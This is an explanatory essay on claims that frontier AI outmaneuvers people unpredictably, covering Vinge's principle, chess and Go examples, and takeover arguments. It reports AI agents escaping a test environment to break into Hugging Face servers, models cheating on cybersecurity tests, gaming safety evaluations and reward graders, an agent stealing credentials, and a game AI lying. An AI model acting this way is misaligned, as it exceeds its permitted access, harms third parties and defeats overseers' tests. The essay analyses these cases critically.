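# Claims that frontier AI can outmaneuver humans in unpredictable ways: the evidence and how the warnings are framed

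## What does it mean to say that AI can outmaneuver people in unpredictable ways?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, which in 2026 include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. That year, researchers, company leaders and journalists repeatedly warned that such models can get the better of people in ways nobody foresees. In a typical warning from July 2026, the news site Axios described models as "breaking rules in ways their creators didn't anticipate" in *AI's alarming new skill*. The warning followed a security test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

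That sentence could mean that nobody at OpenAI could have named the servers the models would attack, that nobody there thought a model would leave a test at all, or that they expected it to happen a few years later. Better isolation of the test would have been enough if only the target was a surprise. But if the surprise was that models could do this already, every safety plan that assumed a few more years is out of date. Axios also reported, citing Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp, that models had gamed their safety tests before, which makes it hard to believe that this kind of behavior was entirely unexpected.

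The phrase "breaking rules" is just as vague. Knowing how a frontier model acquires its behavior helps clarify what the phrase can cover.

### How developers make a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text. The network is a very large web of simulated connections, each with an adjustable strength, or "weight". Its predictions are random at first. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights so that the words that actually came next would have been slightly more likely.

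The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right word. Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after the words "the capital of France is", so the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. The penalty depends only on this probability, but the network comes to store facts about capitals, and much else, because doing so lowers the penalty.

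In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. The score may come from human feedback or from a check with a definite answer, such as whether a mathematical solution is correct (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

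Developers write the training program, choose the data and decide what earns a score. They do not write the model's behavior line by line, and for most of what it does, nobody knows how to write the instructions that would produce it. *To regulate or not to regulate AI?* (Mafinyani, 2026) contrasts this with a banking app, whose programmers write rules of the form "if this, then that", and compares a trained network to a riverbed carved by water. Nobody can point to a line of code that makes a model honest, as a bank's programmer can point to the one that refuses an overdraft. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed", by repeating one simple optimization step on a vast amount of computing power.

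A model by itself answers a request with a piece of text. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers build one by wrapping a model in software that prompts it to make a plan and then carry it out step by step. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, reported that agents often got stuck in loops and failed at crucial steps. Three years later, some agents were inside another company's production systems. Tools made this possible, since a chatbot without them can mislead the person reading it but cannot log in to a server.

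Developers and outside testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark resembles a game, with permitted moves and a way of winning, so it is a convenient place to see what outmaneuvering might involve.

### Three ways to outmaneuver someone

To outmaneuver someone is to defeat their aims in a way they did not prepare for, whether they are an opponent or whoever set the rules. Suppose an agent in a security benchmark must break into a practice server and retrieve a secret string of characters. A scoring program awards a point when the agent submits the string.

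The agent might win within the rules by finding a flaw in the server's defenses that their builders had missed. In that case, it has outmaneuvered the defenders. The testers may be startled, but the agent has done what they asked.

An agent might also exploit badly written rules. If the scoring program accepts any string of the right length, for example, the agent can submit junk and get the point. Nobody thought to forbid this, and the testers learn nothing about the agent's skill at breaking into servers, which the test was meant to measure.

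The AI might also act outside the environment the rules cover, by leaving the practice server and getting into another machine that holds the answers. A better-worded scoring rule would not help much here. The losing party may also never have agreed to take part, as was the case with Hugging Face.

News reports mix these cases together. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) uses "goes rogue" for an agent that takes action beyond the task people gave it. That definition fits the third case best but could also cover the junk string. Measurements can mix the cases too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Axios reported that, by this standard, every model the institute examined in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's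 GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Opening a forbidden file on the practice server would count as cheating, but handing in junk might not if no instruction ruled it out. The percentages therefore measure neither how often models escape nor how often they exploit loopholes of every kind.

An AI system can outmaneuver people without being more capable than them in general, because it needs only the abilities that the particular contest calls for. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark warns of AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replies that present systems are nowhere near people's general capabilities. Even if Mitchell is right, a model could still outmaneuver a team of security engineers. Pachocki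 similarly argues that AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, well before it surpasses all of them.

### Three things that may be unpredictable

The word "unpredictable" can also mean three things. It can refer to the particular action a system will take next, such as which square on a board or which server it will choose. It can refer to the kind of behavior, such as whether a model will ever lie to its testers. And it can refer to when an ability will appear.

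People often know what kind of event could happen without knowing whether it will. *Cyber attacks?*, a Down To Earth essay on how AI developers might anticipate failures, uses insurance as a comparison. Homeowners buy a policy without knowing whether their house will flood, because floods are a familiar enough risk to prepare for.

Warnings seldom specify which of the three they mean, and some shift between them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told reporters in August 2026 that people would not keep control of AI by "just outthinking them", and later that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years, as Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI*. The first remark is about people being outwitted and the second is about which abilities will exist by a certain date, so someone could accept either and reject the other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January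 2026 that disaster is plausible because AI is unpredictable, according to Semafor's summary of his essay. The dangers in that summary include autocratic states using AI for repression and individuals making bioweapons, and much of the uncertainty about those dangers is about people.

Setting the ways of outmaneuvering against the things that may be unpredictable gives nine distinct claims.

| | The next move | The kind of behavior | The date an ability appears |
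|---|---|---|---|
| **Winning within the rules** | A Go program plays a stone where no expert was looking | A program in a strategy game that permits lying sends a rival a made-up excuse | A Go program beats a top professional years before most experts expected it |
| **Exploiting badly written rules** | An agent hands in a junk string that the scoring program happens to accept | A model that earns points for persuading graders gets better at persuading them and no better at being right | A new model finds loopholes in a test that all earlier models had missed |
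| **Acting outside the arena** | An agent under test breaks into a company that might hold the answers | Agents that should work in isolation begin to message one another | A swarm of agents becomes able to take over the internet |

Some of these examples are real events, while others are invented or forecast. The Go program is AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Bengio and colleagues describe both the program's made-up excuse that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend and the experiment on persuading graders. The messaging also happened. Mafinyani reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages in the episode that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The junk string and the newly found loopholes are invented illustrations. The swarm is a forecast by Amodei, who said in September 2026 that it was six months to a year away, according to The Korea Times.

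### Why evidence for one claim need not support another

AlphaGo's victories are good evidence for the top row of the table but poor evidence for the bottom one. The program could only place stones on a board, so however strong it became, it could not tamper with the clock. It also falls outside the UK government's definition of frontier AI, since the 2023 paper excludes powerful systems built for a narrow purpose and names AlphaGo as one of them.

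An agent's escape from its test environment doesn't by itself show that it can outthink people. It may have found a security gap that somebody overlooked, which takes persistence more than brilliance. Axios noted that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards against hacking for the July test, so the break-in is better evidence of what those models can do than of what the versions sold to the public will do.

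Bengio and colleagues argue that for people to lose control of an AI system, the system must be sufficiently capable, it must tend to use its capabilities harmfully, and someone must have deployed it where it has the access to do harm. These conditions help explain why the rows differ. A brilliant move within the rules is evidence only of capability. It doesn't show whether the same system would use that capability against the people running it, or whether they have given it the access to do so.

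Some aspects of a model's behavior are also easier to predict than others. Based on the UK institute's tests, an evaluator who runs GPT-5.6 Sol a thousand times on similar tasks should expect about 126 attempts to cheat, but can't tell which runs those will be or what the model will try in them. The UK government observed that average performance over many tasks improves fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, while the arrival of specific abilities is much harder to foresee. A person might therefore forecast the general level of next year's models quite well and still miss a new skill that matters for security.

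Surprising behavior is not always a sign of skill. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Few people watching the training would have predicted this, but the agent did not outmaneuver anyone. The many examples of odd or erratic behavior support a warning that AI is unreliable, but they support a warning that it can outmaneuver people only if the behavior also achieves something despite resistance.

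### Surprising to whom?

An event can surprise the public without surprising specialists. The Hugging Face break-in looked unprecedented to most readers in July 2026. The security company Xbow then disclosed that its own agent had broken into a system seven months earlier, during a lab test in which staff forgot to switch on the guardrails. The agent stole credentials and used them to explore the target's internal chat and cloud accounts. Axios reported the disclosure the same week. Much of the public's surprise came from not knowing what Xbow's engineers had already learned about agents.

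Surprise among developers is stronger evidence because they know the most about a model. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. The UK government noted that many unanticipated abilities went unnoticed until users came across them after release. However, developers may fail to foresee something because they rushed or lacked tests, and more care would have prevented that kind of surprise.

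The remaining possibility is that nobody could have predicted the behavior, even in principle. The sources that come closest to claiming this stop short of it. Bengio and colleagues write that emergent capabilities are "hard to predict, even with full information about the training setup", but not that predicting them is impossible. Pachocki says that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalize (apply what they learned in training to new situations) and doubts that one will arrive soon "at least without the help of more powerful AI", which leaves open the possibility of such a theory.

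The claim that AI is unpredictable in principle must mean that people less capable than the system could not work out its move in advance by any shortcut. It can't mean that prediction is always impossible, because a copy of a model run with the same weights, input and random numbers would, on an idealized computer, produce the same output. But running the copy takes as much work as the behavior itself, and the prediction fails as soon as the agent meets a live website that the copy did not see. No incident can establish that there is no shortcut, because an incident shows only that certain people failed to see something coming. Establishing it takes an argument about what predicting a more capable system would require.

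## How can you expect to lose to an opponent whose moves you cannot predict?

A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move but has every reason to expect to lose. This unpredictability follows from Vinge's principle, an argument that a weaker player has no shortcut for predicting a stronger one.

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could predict its exact move in any position, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you cannot predict all of its moves. This also applied to its programmers. In writing a program that could beat them, they gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves "without machine aid", as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* puts it. Arbital was an online encyclopedia, and much of its material on AI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky,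 who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Yudkowsky limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, but when he tried a story like that, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but the character's plans will be no cleverer than the ones the author can think up.

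Vinge (1993) turned this into a claim about forecasting in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In the version titled *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Yudkowsky makes the weaker claim that you can't foresee a stronger player's exact moves, though you may know other things about the player. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two similar replies to Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence (an AI smarter than any person) would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would still rule out some futures, even if predictions became much less reliable.

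### The same moves and the opposite result

Yudkowsky calls the beginner's state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a player gets stronger, you become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. This sounds odd because a game consists only of moves, so it seems that anyone with a probability for every move should be able to work out a probability for the result.

An imaginary opponent called RandomBlue shows why that doesn't work. You are playing Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves, and you can't tell which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. Your forecast is crude but well calibrated: things you give a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. RandomBlue then replaces Deep Blue and picks its moves at random, using the probabilities in your forecast. You have the same beliefs about each machine's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

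As a simplified case, suppose that on each turn only one of the 20 moves keeps the machine in a winning position, and you don't know which. Deep Blue searches ahead and finds that move every time. RandomBlue picks it one time in 20. After ten turns Deep Blue is still winning, but RandomBlue has only a (1/20)^10 chance of still winning, or about one in ten trillion. Your 5% forecasts were right for both machines, but they left out how each machine's choice depends on which move is good.

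You would not need the 5% forecasts if you could calculate every line of play. The rules of chess determine what every move leads to, but nobody can work all of it out. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that even Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, cannot do so. So when a player you know to be stronger makes a surprising move, you learn something new about chess, namely that the move is probably better than it looked, whereas when RandomBlue makes one, you learn only which move was picked at random.

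Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of confidence. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above the opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. For a gap of 400 points, the formula gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For 800 points it gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player can therefore expect one point from 11 games in the first case and one from 101 in the second. Nothing in the formula refers to a move, because the ratings come entirely from past results. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, applied it to a game between an amateur rated about 1100 (titotal's own estimated level) and Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. The amateur's chance of winning came out at one in 1.3 million, although titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large.

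This confidence can come from past results or from knowing a player's goal. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he expects to arrive because the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the streets.

One reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path and always ends up in the hole. Another replied that you can deduce where the ball will end up from the odds of each bounce, but you can't deduce that Kasparov will win from the odds of each of his moves unless you also know that he is trying to. A third compared the driver to a thermostat. Nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on tomorrow, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the room will stay at 20 degrees. The heating varies because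 the thermostat adjusts it to offset whatever would otherwise change the temperature.

The main difficulty with frontier AI is knowing its goal. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the goal of winning, but the developers of a frontier model can only infer what goal it has come to pursue. If you knew that such a model was extremely capable, you could predict that it would achieve its goal even without knowing what the goal was.

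### How much room the game leaves

Vinge's principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 9!, or 362,880, different orders, and simple strategies cover all of them. Anyone who knows these strategies can draw against a perfect machine. Yampolskiy (2020) adds in *On Controllability of AI* that a person can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program by reading its source code. The rules of chess are just as public, but they allow far more possible games than any player can work through.

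Another difficulty is that nobody knows all the rules of the physical world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when people cannot think of all its possible strategies in advance. In the strong form, they would not recognize the winning strategy even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century would have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over nearby surfaces. They would not have recognized even an accurate sketch of an air conditioner as a way to do it, because they didn't know that gases heat up when compressed and cool as they expand.

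Every game also takes place in the physical world. In a joking example from Arbital, a noughts-and-crosses machine turns some of its transistors into a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. In a real case, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also began inside a closed test. A developer who relies on a task being simple therefore has to be sure that the system can't act outside it.

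People disagree about how much room for surprise the real world leaves. Yampolskiy quotes two arguments for expecting strong uncontainability. The first is that human psychology is complicated, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, even though they had the same kind of brain as people in the 20th. But people know some domains very well. Chemists can be confident that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The two sides are compatible if the room for surprise varies by field, with much less of it in basic chemistry than in persuasion.

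An AI's strategies can surprise people without being better than theirs. Arbital notes that a program may search a part of a rich domain that people find hard to explore while being less competent than they are overall, and that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Experts who saw AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol could also judge the program by its other results. When a player has no track record, a baffling move usually suggests that the player is weak. Suppose a strong engine makes a move that looks absurd to you on one turn in 20, and a player choosing moves at random does so on ten turns in 20. An absurd move from an unknown opponent then multiplies the odds that you are facing the random player rather than the engine by ten.

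### Can anyone prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out to turn Vinge's principle into a formal result. His 2019 paper gives a proof by contradiction, which has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Making the same decisions makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
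4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The proof works only if "the decisions" means all of them, or at least all that matter. Suppose you could predict 90% of a chess engine's moves, with your misses falling at random. Your chance of matching the engine through a 40-move game would be 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. In nearly every game you would have to find at least one move yourself, and a single blunder can lose. You could therefore predict most of the engine's moves and still be a much weaker player. Many of those moves are easy to guess, such as recapturing when its queen is taken. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, which is compatible with predicting most of them, but the word "unpredictable" on its own suggests something much stronger.

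The proof also doesn't rule out predicting an opponent's moves with the help of a machine. A reader of Arbital's article on Vinge's principle asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its computations on paper. In principle a person could, though the reader conceded that it would take too long to be feasible. A second computer running the same program makes this practical. Its owner can then play as well as Deep Blue, but this doesn't contradict the definition in step 4, which compares a superintelligence with people who don't have a copy of it. AI developers can likewise test a copy of a model, but somebody still has to recognize a harmful plan on seeing it, and they might not if the model is strongly uncontainable.

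Yampolskiy himself allows for statistical prediction, writing that his result doesn't rule out analysis that does better than chance. He proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing something. The usual formula adds up p × log₂(p/q) over the possibilities, where q is the probability before and p the probability after. If a move raises your estimate that the computer is winning from 50% to 90%, the surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. His rule of thumb is that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. That can't hold everywhere, because in noughts and crosses the gap can be enormous without producing any surprise. RandomBlue could also surprise you several times a game and still play far worse than you do.

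Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but the proof doesn't establish this, because safety doesn't require predicting every action. Stockfish's programmers can guarantee that it will never move a bishop like a rook, even though nobody can say which move it will choose. He also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever show a given kind of behavior. But an engineer needs the answer for only one program, and can design that program to make the answer easy to find. Some processes can also be predicted in outline even though nobody can predict them in detail. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found simplified models that reproduce the large-scale behavior of such processes without tracking the small-scale steps.

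None of this is very reassuring about the AI systems of 2026, whose developers didn't design them to be easy to check. But that is a result of how developers currently build AI, not of the definition of superintelligence, and it could change.

### Where more intelligence buys little foresight

Some things are unpredictable for everyone. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially, so even a small error soon ruins a forecast. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of an idealized, frictionless pinball table. Three round disks stand in a triangle, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

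Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimeters, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 centimeters. Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly off the center of a disk, at a sideways distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If the player's aim is off by a tiny amount db, the angle is off by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it came in, so the error in its direction is twice as large, 2dθ. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

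2L dθ = (2L/R) × db/cos θ.

Because cos θ is never greater than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5 for these disks.

Suppose the player can place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 meters. After 12 bounces, the error is 5^12 times larger, or about 2.4 centimeters. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the center might miss it. If the player can place the ball only to within a millimeter, the error is about as large after two bounces. Making the aim ten million times more precise lets the player predict only ten more bounces. No intelligence can do much better, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to fix the ball's position more exactly without making its speed less certain.

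AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) criticizes a familiar kind of story about superintelligence, in which the AI says something that slightly alters a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, and this starts a chain of events that ends in catastrophe exactly as the AI planned. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous because the chain would sooner or later pass through something chaotic. Chaotic activity in the brain can also become unpredictable in less than a second, so an AI might be unable to simulate a particular person accurately enough to find the words that would sway them. AI Impacts hasn't yet tested this against the obvious evidence of how well people have managed to brainwash one another.

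Chaos rules out only plans that nobody can revise along the way, so it is a weaker obstacle to an opponent that keeps correcting its course. Professional pinball players hardly ever let the ball bounce at random. They catch it on a flipper and aim for ramps that bring it back to them, so they score mostly where the ball's path is predictable. A thermostat doesn't need a weather forecast because it responds to the temperature as it changes. An AI that adjusts its plan every hour needs to predict only about an hour ahead.

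The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones, because nobody can predict the distant future in detail and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people assisted by narrow AI tools could hold their own against a superintelligence. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller gains in chaotic settings, but doubts that the gains fall to almost nothing, since finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult. The Swedish figures might also reflect that running a company takes charm as well as cognitive ability.

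A contest that happens only once is also harder to predict. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's post *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that when uncertainty is great, an advantage in intelligence shows up only on average over a very long time, so it might not decide a single struggle for control of the world. Suppose the more intelligent side wins 55% of contests. It then has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests, but only a 55% chance of winning a single one. Whether this is reassuring depends on the size of the advantage. With a gap of 800 Elo points, luck matters little even in one game.

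### "Hard calls" and "easy calls"

The best-known use of the chess argument is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". A hard call is a prediction about details, such as when or how something will happen. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the one easy call is that whoever builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it, with consequences that threaten humanity's survival.

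Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the distinction with a melting ice cube and a game against Stockfish. Nobody can say where each molecule of the ice will end up, but the ice will melt in a warm drink because its molecules move at random and the randomness averages out. Stockfish's moves are far from random, and the forecast that it will win depends on its having a goal and the means to reach it. The forecast about superintelligence therefore depends on these too, whereas the forecast about ice requires no goal.

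The book also tells a story about how an AI might wipe out humanity, but *Resources for Part II*, another part of the supplement, says the story isn't a prediction. Each twist may be plausible, but a story with ten twists, each 80% likely, comes true only about 11% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many different sequences of events lead to the same ending, so the ending can be far more likely than any one of them. That is true, but the ending is likely overall only if most of the alternatives also end badly, and the chess comparison can't show that they do.

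The argument that people would lose to a superintelligence needs a premise about its goals. Stockfish plays to checkmate its opponent, whereas an AI might have a goal that does people no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. Yampolskiy agrees that an AI's final goals could be anything, but expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to converge on the same intermediate ones. If this premise is wrong, a superintelligence could achieve all its goals without defeating anyone.

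Reviewers disagree about how much of the book's argument to accept. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* is critical of the book but accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, and considers this the book's strongest argument. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI, what will happen before the first superhuman system exists, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

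The most concrete reply comes from titotal, who was answering an earlier version of the argument. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster and said that one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. In response, titotal removed some of Stockfish 14's pieces and played against it at full strength.

| Pieces Stockfish played without | titotal's advantage in material | titotal's chance of winning |
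|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | About 1 in 1.3 million (Elo estimate) |
| A rook | 14% | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | About 50% |
| The queen | 30% | About 90% |

By avoiding gross blunders and trading off pieces at every opportunity, titotal lost only one game in ten when Stockfish played without its queen. By the Elo formula, a player would need a rating of about 3,900 to do as well against Stockfish in an even game. Yet Stockfish was no easier to predict than before, and it still laid traps that titotal fell into. The expected result changed because of the material on the board, while the uncertainty about the next move stayed the same. As with RandomBlue, this shows that unpredictability was never the reason to expect defeat.

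As titotal acknowledges, the experiment doesn't show what humanity's equivalent of an extra queen would be. The real world has secrets, new technologies and betrayals, all of which favor the cleverer side. The handicap also helps only a player who knows how to use it. As a child, titotal regularly lost to a father who played without his queen. One reader of the post raised a more basic problem. In chess both players know the game has started, but a superintelligence might hide the contest from people until it was sure of winning.

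Other writers have used chess programs to ask how good an AI would have to be to beat people. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish evaluates as wins because it has extra pieces. Stockfish still easily beats every human opponent, so finding mistakes in an AI's reasoning doesn't prove that people could beat it. More people and more time might not help either. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters working together, with a whole day to agree on each move, against AlphaZero, a 2017 program that taught itself chess in under 24 hours. Nobody has tried this, but its author would bet a lifetime's savings on AlphaZero. The essay also insists that superintelligence is not omnipotence, and even AlphaZero has to follow the rules of chess.

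## Have AI systems found winning moves that experts did not expect?

Yes, and the best-known example is a move that AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played in a game of Go in Seoul in March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. You capture stones by occupying every empty point next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so no computer can work through every continuation.

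Until 2015, the best Go programs played only as well as good amateurs. AlphaGo then beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Its next opponent, Lee Sedol, was far stronger, with 18 international titles. Lee predicted he would win by a landslide. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian AI specialist, also expected Lee to win, and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation thought the chances were even. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

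### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search program, as Silver, Huang and colleagues explained in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). Its policy network gave every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained this network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. A second copy then improved by playing against itself. Its games supplied the training data for the value network, which estimated who would win from a given position.

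The search program explored continuations from the current position, one simulation at a time. At each step of a simulation, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + P × √N / (1 + n),

leaving out a constant that multiplies the second term. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, and P is the policy network's probability for it. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that went on to try this move. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a game played out quickly from there. That score then counted toward the average of every move on the path. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move that the most simulations had tried.

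The second term lets the search try moves to which the policy network gives a low probability. Suppose the network gives an obvious move a probability of 0.5 and an odd one 0.0001, and all the simulations so far have tried the obvious move. After 100 simulations, the second term is about 0.05 for the obvious move and 0.001 for the odd one. After a million, the values would be 0.0005 and 0.1, so the search would normally have tried the odd move long before then. If the odd move does well, its Q goes up and the search keeps returning to it.

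### Move 37

In the second game, Lee had a stone on the fourth line from the right edge. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Professionals usually avoided this kind of move because it helps the opponent take territory along the edge. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called the move creative and unique, while his co-commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

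David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, later found that the policy network had put the chance of a person playing there at one in 10,000. AlphaGo had a good model of human play, and its search picked a move that this model rated as very unlikely.

AlphaGo won the game after 211 moves, but it's hard to say how much move 37 contributed. An Younggil, another professional, admired the move but called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought that control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. AlphaGo's assessment of the game is better evidence of superior play than any single move. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, said that AlphaGo had estimated it was strongly favored to win from the middle of the game, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead.

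Some of AlphaGo's other moves surprised people who had misjudged its goal. DeepMind had built it to maximize its probability of winning, however small the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Commentators took move 167 for a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. Someone who kept AlphaGo's goal in mind would have expected slack-looking moves when it was ahead, even if they couldn't predict which ones.

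### What self-play added

AlphaGo's training began with human games, so its originality might have been a small departure from them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this with AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began with random moves (*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017).

AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both jobs. In each position of a game against itself, it ran a search and recorded the proportion of simulations that had tried each move. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the penalty

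(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

along with a small term that kept the weights from growing too large. Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the result the network predicted, π is the search's proportion for a move and p is the network's probability for it. The second part is almost the same penalty that language models receive for predicting the next word, with the search's preferences in place of the word that came next. A better network made the next search better, and the better search gave the network something better to imitate.

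After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then dropped some of them for variations that professionals didn't play.

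AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, it beat the chess program Stockfish 155 times, lost six games and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, but its network was better at picking out the moves worth examining.

### What professionals learned from the programs

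An unexpected move is less worrying if people can learn from it. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. The researchers rated the player's decision more highly when the two estimates were closer.

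The quality of professional Go players' decisions had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo appeared. Besides avoiding old mistakes, players made more moves that nobody had recorded in the same situation before, and these were better than the new moves players had made in the past.

This before-and-after comparison had no control group of professionals who had never heard of AlphaGo, though a sudden rise after decades of stagnation is hard to explain another way. A bigger problem is that a program scored the moves, so anyone who copied the moves a program rates highly would score better, whether or not they understood them. Choi, Kang and colleagues analyzed about 750,000 professional moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, which is the easiest part to memorize.

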